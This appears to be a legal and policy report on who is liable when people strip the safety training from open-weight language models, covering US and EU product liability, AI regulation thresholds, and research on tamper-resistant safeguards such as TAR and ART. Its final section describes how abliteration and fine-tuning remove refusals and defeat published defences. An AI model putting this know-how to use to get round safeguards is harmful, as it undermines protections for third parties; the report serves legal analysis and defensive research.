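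The firm would do well under the first test if a court considered only its customers' expectations. But California has let injured bystanders sue under strict liability since Elmore v. American Motors (1969), where the court observed that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect or choose the product. Maria is in that position because she never chose a model without refusals. Still, few ordinary people have settled expectations about how a language model should respond to a request for ransomware, so a court would probably prefer the second test.

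Under that test, once Maria shows that the design caused her injury, the firm has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would help her considerably. The jury would consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and whether that design would be more expensive or less useful. An obvious alternative is the original model, which anyone can run with its refusals intact. The firm would answer that the original is a different product, useless to a security tester who needs working attack code. Courts are often reluctant to condemn a whole category of product, such as alcohol or small cars, just because it hurts some people.

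Maria doesn't need to challenge the whole category of products, because the firm could have kept a few refusals, as Abliteration says it does, or limited the most dangerous abilities to customers it had checked. Whether keeping only some refusals would reliably block hacking requests is a technical question.

In Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses (1999), a New York court considered a school bus that struck a driver while reversing in the bus company's yard. The company had chosen not to buy an optional alarm that sounds when the bus reverses. The court held that leaving out an optional safety device is not a defect if the buyer understands the device, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks. A security company buying a model stripped of its safety training for use in its own laboratory could meet these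 conditions, but an anonymous customer couldn't, because the people at risk from his use of the model are strangers whose safety he may not care about.

### When someone else removed the safeguard

The developer can argue that its model refused to write ransomware when released and that a stranger then changed it. This substantial-modification defence, which the firm lacks, can shift responsibility from a manufacturer to whoever altered the product.

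New York applies it generously. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up its work, and a worker was injured when his hand went through. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though there was evidence that it knew what the factory was doing, because a manufacturer need not design a machine whose safety features nobody can get around. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a young worker lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed. The same court held that a manufacturer that knows people remove a guard may still have to warn users of the danger. A warning could have helped that worker, but it wouldn't have stopped Maria's attacker.

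California's rule favours the injured person, because its standard jury instruction requires the manufacturer to prove that the modification was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. A developer releasing an open-weight model in 2026 could hardly claim this about the removal of safety training, which can happen within hours of a release.

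Foreseeability doesn't win the case for Maria, though. She would still need to show that the original model was defective, which in practice means that the developer could have released something safer. If weights that resist stripping were available at a reasonable cost, she could compare the released model to a machine whose guard comes off with a single screw. The developer will say that no such method works reliably, so that her only real alternative is not to publish weights at all, and that this would deprive millions of lawful users to stop a few criminals. Her lawyer could respond with less drastic measures, such as training the most dangerous knowledge out of the model before release. (The evidence on these methods belongs with the technical comparison.)

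There are also policy arguments for and against holding developers liable. Developers have money, information and the only opportunity to change the model before thousands of people copy it, and they have less reason to prevent foreseeable removal of safety training if they never pay for it. But a developer can't supervise strangers, and liability for whatever they do might persuade careful companies to stop releasing weights while careless or distant ones continue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a court may have to divide blame among the company that made a model, the host, the person who customised it and the user, and that open models make this harder.

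Under current law, the firm is the best party for Maria to sue. It sold the attacker the service, could have monitored what he was doing, and can't blame an unknown modifier for a feature it advertised.

### American bills

Several American proposals would change these rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has favoured lawsuits over new safety regulation, which has made the question of who is liable more pressing.

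The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, has the most detailed rules on people who modify AI systems. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective system, but not for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". A deployer (someone who uses or operates a system) who made such a modification would be liable as a developer. A claimant alleging a defective design would have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

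Read naturally, the definition of substantial modification would exclude most stripping. The developer must not have "authorized or reasonably anticipated" the change, and the change must alter the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. Apache 2.0 authorises changes, and any informed developer anticipates stripping. In those cases the developer would lose this defence and the modifier would not become liable under this rule. A court could read the words to cover any change that was either unauthorised or unanticipated, but that would still exclude someone who stripped an Apache-licensed model in a way the developer anticipated.

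A modifier might be liable under the Act anyway, because the Act defines a developer to include anyone who designs or produces a system for their own use or for others, and it counts fine-tuning as design. The Act also doesn't limit liability to commercial sellers, so Maria could use it against the hobbyist. She would benefit more from another rule, under which the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A firm selling access to a Chinese model stripped of its safety training could therefore be liable for the Chinese laboratory's design. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026) would similarly let claimants sue a deployer in the developer's place in some circumstances.

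Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a House discussion draft on 7 October 2026. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to clarify liability when developers' agents, AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, cause harm. This focus on agents makes the draft a poor fit for Maria's case, where a person asked for ransomware and then used it himself. The draft would fit better if he had told the stripped model to carry out the attack. It would then matter whether "developer" meant the laboratory, the hobbyist or both.

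A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they don't reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack, Stanciuc reports. The bill also covers operators of AI agents and provides for both civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). If a modifier counts as a developer, removing a model's refusals to help with hacking would be an obvious way to fail that test.

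The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a draft bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would leave responsibility with the original developer in many cases where someone else alters a model. Anyone who "substantially" alters a model would become its manufacturer, but an alteration would not count as substantial if the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would enable it. The developer would have to prove that an alteration was substantial. Courts would consider whether the model's refusals were reasonably robust against removal through fine-tuning, and whether the developer had tested for this before releasing the weights. Businesses that host or resell a defective model could share the liability if they helped to cause the harm. The bill would give developers a strong reason to work on tamper resistance, but it would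 be harsh on them if no adequate method existed.

Small modifiers might escape some state proposals. A bill by the Vermont representative Monique Priestley, as summarised by BillTrack50, would make deployers liable as developers if they materially changed a product. Its definition of a deployer excludes individuals and small businesses, so it would not cover the hobbyist in Maria's case, and perhaps not the firm either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes other proposals, which would give companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure. An anonymous modifier is unlikely to accept those conditions.

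Federal bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new proposals on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### The European Union's new directive

Directive 2024/2853 gives injured people in the EU a clearer claim. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly defines software as a product, and its introductory text includes AI systems and software used through the cloud. Under the same text, information is not a product, so a defendant could argue that a file of weights is only data. That argument would be weak for a model that someone can run, and weaker still for a working online service.

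The directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. Manufacturers include anyone who develops a product or markets it under their own name. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer.

A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set in product-safety law. If the law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Stripping a model's safety training plainly increases the risk. But if the original developer listed stripping in its risk assessment, the modifier could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial.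 The modifier might still be liable for developing the stripped version or marketing it under their own name.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) identifies product liability for people who deploy modified models as a legal response to the removal of safeguards. It also notes that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to meet the EU's threshold for treating a modifier as the provider of a general-purpose model. That threshold comes from guidelines on a different set of duties, so it probably doesn't decide who is a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, though a defendant would still cite it.

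The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, which protects most hobbyist modifiers and toolmakers. Large developers are less certain to be protected, because a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it, and its free model may promote a paid service. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Many open-weight releases omit the training code, and Llama's licence restricts use, so Meta would struggle to rely on the exclusion.

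A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. A seller therefore doesn't have a complete defence just because the customer wanted a model that never refuses. But a kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone may stab a person with it, and a seller would argue the same about a general-purpose model. No court has yet applied this new test to a model whose safety training was removed.

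Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used professionally. They can't recover purely financial losses, so the directive does little for someone who loses savings to a scam written with a model whose safety training has been removed.

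Several rules make the claim easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

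A third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The directive's example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. The claimant must still prove the defect, so a seller isn't liable merely because a criminal used its product.

### The same attack in Germany

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill to do this, which would replace the country's Product Liability Act. The deadline matters because a directive can't by itself impose duties on one private party towards another. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and an injured person may have to seek compensation from the state for any loss that law doesn't cover.

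Suppose the ransomware also reaches a clinic in Leipzig, where the firm has customers, and injures Jonas, another heart patient. Assume that a German court hears his case under the German law implementing the directive. The directive covers his injury. The firm charges for the service, so it can't use the exclusion for non-commercial software, and it is a manufacturer because it markets the model under its own brand. The model entered the market in January 2027, after the new rules took effect. Jonas doesn't have to prove that the firm was careless, and he can ask the court to order the firm to produce its records of what the attacker requested.

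Jonas would still have to prove a defect, and the firm would probably contest that point hardest. It would argue that its model did what a general tool should do and that only the attacker made it dangerous. Jonas would argue that the public is entitled to expect a service open to anonymous customers to refuse requests for ransomware, or at least notice them. He has the better argument if the firm advertised the service as unrestricted, because courts consider how a product is presented.

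Jonas's claim against the original developer is much weaker. The developer released its model in the summer of 2026, so the old rules apply, and lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover software that comes without a physical object. Even under the new rules, the developer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. Jonas would have to argue that the model was already defective at release because people could easily remove its refusals. The directive's defence for unknown risks would not help the developer much, because it applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, and everyone in the field knew about stripping.

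Jonas could also sue for negligence under section 823 of the German Civil Code, which requires people who create a source of danger to take reasonable precautions. The court would ask whether those precautions were meant to guard against a deliberate crime, so the attacker's decision to commit one wouldn't automatically defeat the claim. This is Jonas's only realistic claim against the hobbyist, and he would have to prove that posting the model was careless.

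The Leipzig clinic has no claim under the directive, because it is an organisation and used its computers for work. It could sue under section 823 instead, since a German appeal court has treated the deletion of stored data as damage to property. However, that section generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss. The Fresno clinic would face much the same limit in California.

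## AI regulation and the people who modify models

Maria and Jonas could sue the firm that sold access to a stripped model only after the ransomware had injured them. AI regulation requires companies to take steps such as testing a model, publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, and a public body can enforce those duties before anyone is hurt. Legislators have mostly placed the duties on the few companies that train the largest models, using thresholds for computing power, revenue or both. Removing safety training takes very little computing power, and few modifiers earn much from it, so almost all of them fall below the thresholds.

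### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a working application, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Weights on their own are a model, and they become part of a system when someone adds software such as a chat interface.

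Most of the duties fall on the provider. A provider is a person or company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Placing something on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that uploads weights to a public repository can meet that test, but a hobbyist who posts a model stripped of its safety training for free has a good argument that the activity wasn't commercial.

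Most modifiers wouldn't have to restore any refusals even if they became providers, because the duties on providers of ordinary general-purpose models don't cover how a model responds to dangerous requests. These providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

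### The one-third rule

The Commission's guidelines call a person who alters someone else's general-purpose model a downstream modifier. A modifier becomes a provider only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of very large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission treats an alteration that used more than a third of the computation used to train the original as an indication of such a change.

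A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the figures are:

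- Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 operations
- Further training on 10 million tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

Removing the model's safety training with those 10 million tokens takes about 1/500,000 of the computation needed to meet the rule's threshold. A modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, which only a well-funded laboratory could afford. Editing the weights directly can take even less computation, because the modifier mainly has to run the model on sample prompts. Running this model on a million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, or one 15-millionth of the threshold.

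Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original developer used and can't estimate it. In that case, the guidelines use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The 10-million-token job would need nearly 8,000 times as much computation to reach even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

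The rule also becomes more lenient as the original model's training compute increases. If a developer uses ten times as much compute, the threshold for modifiers rises tenfold, although a copy of the stronger model with its safety training removed is probably more dangerous. This makes sense only because the Commission wanted to identify people who had in effect built a new model. It acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify.

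The Commission could go further, because the guidelines aren't binding and the one-third figure is only indicative. It could argue that removing refusals from a model capable of helping with biological weapons significantly changes the systemic risk, even if the removal took little computation. The modifier would reply that they had relied on the Commission's own published test. Only the EU's Court of Justice could give a final answer, and a regulator bringing such a case would probably pursue a company that sells access to the model rather than an anonymous uploader.

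### Selling or repurposing a stripped model

If a company builds a product on a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the guidelines treat the company as the model's provider even if it doesn't meet the one-third test. Meta withholds its licence for Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU but lets Europeans use products that contain those models. A company could therefore dispute whether Meta has excluded the market clearly enough.

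The firm in Jonas's case would in any event be the provider of an AI system, because it offers customers a working service under its own brand. Since August 2026 such a provider has had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. It must also mark generated text, pictures and sound so that software can recognise them, but a service that writes ransomware on request can comply with both rules.

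Article 25 of the Act makes some people who alter a system responsible as its provider, but only for high-risk systems. The Act defines these mostly by their use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring, education or policing. Someone becomes the provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that adapted a stripped model to rank job applicants would be covered because that is a high-risk use. A stripped chatbot that explains how to make explosives is not high-risk under this definition, however dangerous it is. The EU has also postponed most of the duties for these uses until December 2027.

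### The ban on systems that make abuse or intimate images

The EU has gone further on sexual imagery. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The agreed ban covers people who market a system for making such material and people who use one to make it. It also covers people who market a system without reasonable measures to prevent that use.

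That last part is the Act's closest thing to a rule against stripping safeguards, because sellers who have removed an image model's filters will struggle to show that they took reasonable measures. It has no computing threshold, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

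The ban applies to systems placed on the market, so a website that undresses people in uploaded photographs is a much easier target than a hobbyist's file of weights. National authorities will enforce the ban, while prosecutors will continue to handle criminal offences involving the same imagery. The ban doesn't cover text, so a language model that can't produce images and whose safety training has been removed with Heretic falls outside it, unless someone connects the model to an image generator.

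### The original developer's duties

The AI Act addresses the removal of safety training more directly through the original developer. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to providers of open-source models.

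The 70-billion-parameter model falls below the threshold, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, exceeds it at roughly 3.6 × 10^25. The developer of a model above the threshold has to consider what will happen once other people can alter the weights. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, explicitly calls for safety measures that can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to release the model. Companies that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act by other means.

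Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine the providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are most useful before release, since a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

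A regulator could therefore act against a developer that publishes a very capable model without considering how easily people can remove its safety training. But if the developer took care and a stranger removed the training anyway, little in the Act applies to the stranger. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute that would cover such a person.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main American state laws on advanced models set an even higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about one sixteenth of that. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1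 million for each violation.

SB 53 counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning together with that used in the original training, so a copy of a large enough model with its safety training removed could itself be a frontier model. A hobbyist who spends a few dollars altering a model that cost hundreds of millions doesn't become a frontier developer by doing so, because that definition depends on the computing power the person has used or intends to use.

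One provision requires frontier developers to tell the state within 15 days about any critical safety incident, including an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. The Apache licence permits modification, so removing safety training from an Apache-licensed model wouldn't count as unauthorised. If someone removed it from a model whose licence forbids this, and a person died as a result, the developer would probably have to file a report, but the modifier would have no duty to do so.

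New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, follow the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that RAISE and SB 53 impose duties only on model developers. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor could usefully ask whether a developer tested how well its safeguards still work once the weights are public.

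| Law | Who has the main duties | Size threshold | Typical modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers | For modifiers, a third of the original training computation | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10^26 operations; the fullest duties also need $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Not covered |
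| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Not covered |
| Texas AI law | Anyone who develops or deploys a system with a banned aim | None | Covered only with that aim |

### The Texas bans

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also forbids developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The Act sets no minimum revenue or computing power, and its definition of a developer includes someone who gives a system away in Texas.

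Anna, who posts a stripped model for research and fiction, has none of these aims. Ben advertised his copy as a model that writes ransomware, and the attorney general could argue that he was encouraging crime. Ben might answer that his customers had already decided to commit crimes. The words "sole intent" would make the image ban hard to apply to a general model, since almost any image model without a filter can also make lawful pictures.

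Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the defendant 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the defendant could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be fixed. The Act also protects a defendant when another person uses the system in a prohibited way, which would help most distributors. The Texas law covers small modifiers whom the other state laws don't cover, but only those whose purpose is already close to criminal. The state can bring a civil case against them, which has a lower standard of proof than a prosecution.

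### California's earlier attempt to cover derivatives

California nearly adopted a broader rule in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, which expressly covered altered copies of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. In the version described in a California State Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned copy would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, about seven million times the computation in the 10-million-token example.

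Copies altered with less computation were "covered model derivatives", and the original developer remained responsible for them. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. A developer releasing weights would therefore have had to plan for others removing the safety training, while the people who removed it would have had no duties under the bill.

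Supporters of open models objected that nobody can guarantee what strangers will do with a published model, and the sponsors narrowed the bill in response. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amended bill covered only harms that the developer caused or materially enabled. The overview also discusses the case of a safe model that a bad actor modifies. It remained hard to say when a model is safe. If anyone can remove a model's refusals in ten minutes, a critic can argue that the model was dangerous when released and that its refusals only hid the danger temporarily, while the developer can argue that the model was safe until someone else made it dangerous.

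Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that the bill regulated models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept a computing threshold but dropped the duty to prevent harm from derivative models.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The proposals have nevertheless become much stronger over the year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. A summary from Trahan's office lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" among the draft's defined terms, so the drafters had at least considered altered models, though the frontier rules applied to developers.

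The original FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would have displaced California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. Senate negotiators also discussed overriding state laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a plan for the most capable models that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government stop an unsafe release. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

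Three newer proposals had appeared by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before each release of an advanced model. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

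A power to block releases matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because no decision made after publication can affect every copy. An evaluator could fine-tune the model, see how quickly its refusals disappear and test what it can then do. If the modified model would give real help with a biological weapon, the regulator could refuse permission for the release. This would depend on the standards, and a regulator that tested only the model's original refusals would learn little about the version that criminals are likely to use.

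These powers target the company that trains the model. In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues mention no duties for hobbyists who alter a model. The SAFE draft's emergency power might apply to a business that sells access to a frontier model stripped of its safety training, if the final text lets the Commerce Secretary halt a model regardless of who runs it.

A critic of the SAFE draft says that it would make developers answer for later fine-tuned versions of their models. Hashim and colleagues describe the relevant provision as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description supports the critic only if it is read broadly. If an agent whose safety training has been removed attacks a hospital that its user never mentioned, the action is unintended, but a court would have to decide whether the altered copy still counts as the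 developer's model. If the user asked for the attack, the developer would also argue that the model did what its user intended. The critic could reply that the developer's intention is the one that counts, and that no developer intended its model to attack hospitals. The draft could settle the matter by expressly excluding or including harm that results from someone else's removal of safeguards.

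The sponsors present the bill as a check on the companies that build frontier models. When they published an outline in November, Jacobs said that no industry gets to police itself and called the bill a floor that states could build on. Maloy said that developers should show they have "done their homework" before wide use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) doesn't mention fine-tuned versions or open weights. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text, which they released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

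### Regulating by effect instead of computation

The amount of computing power used in training is a reasonable way to find companies that are building powerful new models. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an auditor can check it against hardware records. But it is a very poor way to find people who remove safeguards, because it barely indicates whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

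A law could instead regulate alterations by their effect on the model. The Future of Life Institute takes this approach in its model liability bill, where the definition of a substantial alteration begins with a material change in what the model can do or how it behaves. A regulatory version might apply to anyone who publishes a modified model that answers dangerous requests much more often than the original. If the threshold were, for example, a 30-percentage-point rise in compliance, the rule would cover the average modified model in Sokhansanj's tests.

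A pure effects test would also catch some people who never meant to remove safeguards, since innocent fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. A small company that trains an open model on 5,000 appointment messages to answer calls for dentists probably has no idea whether the model has become more willing to discuss explosives. Under the test, the company would have to check before sharing the model, and might have to repair a safeguard it never meant to touch. Testing for one or two dangers might be cheap, but testing for dozens, in several languages, would be a serious burden for a company with four employees, and many such companies would stop publishing their models.

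Customisation is also the main reason many people choose open weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues for a legal safe harbour for open weights, as developers who want a model they can modify and run themselves increasingly start with a Chinese one. Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Both have a point about costs, because if American and European modifiers had to run expensive tests and others did not, some of the work would move elsewhere.

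The choice of baseline is another problem. If the law compares an altered model with its original, someone who slightly weakens a very cautious model may break the rule, while someone who starts with a model that rarely refuses may not, because its safeguards can't get much weaker. People modifying GLM-5.3 would have had this advantage because its developer released it with weak safeguards. An absolute standard would avoid this problem, but it would also apply to developers whose original models fail it. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot showed that scores also depend on the wording of the test requests, so a regulator would have to fix the prompts and grading method in advance. Modifiers could then tune their models to pass.

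A narrower rule would work better than either a computing threshold or a pure effects test. It could apply only to people who publish or sell an altered model knowing that their changes removed its refusals on a short list of grave dangers, and only if the model is capable enough to give real help with them. The rule would not cover the dentists' supplier unless the company carried on after someone had shown it the problem. It also would not cover a researcher who removed a model's refusals but kept the copy in the laboratory. It would often cover Heretic's users, and a seller such as Abliteration would have to keep refusals on the listed dangers or check who its customers were.

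Such a rule would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge in the United States. It would also be hard to enforce against individuals, because a regulator built to supervise a dozen large companies could not practically inspect more than a thousand modifiers. The regulator could supervise the few businesses that sell access and the few accounts that repackage most of the files.

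## Technical tamper resistance compared with legal deterrence

A regulator can't inspect more than a thousand modifiers, but a developer might be able to make their work harder before releasing a model. To make models tamper-resistant, researchers have trained them against simulated tampering, tried to protect refusals in particular, tried to erase dangerous knowledge, and left that knowledge out of the training data. Most of the training methods have failed when other researchers tested them. Data filtering has done best, though only on small models and for one kind of knowledge. A developer can also limit who gets the weights.

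### Training that anticipates tampering

The best-known method of this kind is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first suppresses the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, and then simulates attacks on the model during further training. After each simulated attack, the training program measures how much of the knowledge has come back and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would recover less. In simplified form, it tries to minimise this sum:

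a × D + b × C

D measures the dangerous knowledge in the attacked copy, C measures the ordinary ability that the released model has lost, and a and b set how much each counts. For biology, the researchers set a to 4 and b to 1. Without C, the program could succeed by destroying the model's ordinary ability.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The test used four-option multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, a harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% and the protected one 28.1%. Across 26 different attempts to retrain the protected model, its average score was 35.2%. But protection also lowered the model's score on ordinary subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

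Qi, Wei and colleagues soon undermined this result in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They repeated three of the attacks on a newer version of the protected model, running each one five times with different random settings. For each attack, the best run brought the biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were not misreported, but an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%.

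Qi and colleagues also found side effects that had not shown up in the first tests. The protected model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It even became more willing to answer harmful requests on other subjects. These faults would make it unfit to sell as a general-purpose model.

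### Protecting refusals from abliteration

TAR and similar methods assume that an attacker will retrain the model, but abliteration edits the weights directly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that abliteration defeats several of these defences. One of them, SEAM, makes a model lose its general ability if someone retrains it for harmful purposes, which does nothing against a person who never retrains it. On one set of harmful requests, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model protected by SEAM complied with 2% before abliteration and 73% afterwards. With TAR, compliance rose from 5% to 26% on the same set and from 4% to 62% on another.

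Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART) is a defence that simulates abliteration, the removal of a model's refusals, during training. At each step, the program makes a temporary copy of the model without refusals, measures how readily that copy produces harmful answers, and changes the original to make such answers less likely. On a small Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. The protected model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

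The results on the larger Llama model were less encouraging. ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but retraining succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. When ART was combined with TAR, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and retraining 43%. Someone removing safety training needs only one method that works, so the higher figure matters more.

Other researchers have tried to make refusals harder to find or isolate. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models to give long, reasoned refusals instead of a stock phrase, which spreads refusal behaviour more widely through the model. Their refusal rates stayed above 90% after abliteration, while those of ordinary models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. Tampering also made the protected models less coherent, so a modifier would get a worse product. *Fail-Closed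 Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training several independent refusal mechanisms, so that disabling one leaves the others in place. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the internal signal that abliteration targets, but this improved refusal scores after abliteration by only 2.16 points on one model and 14.70 on another.

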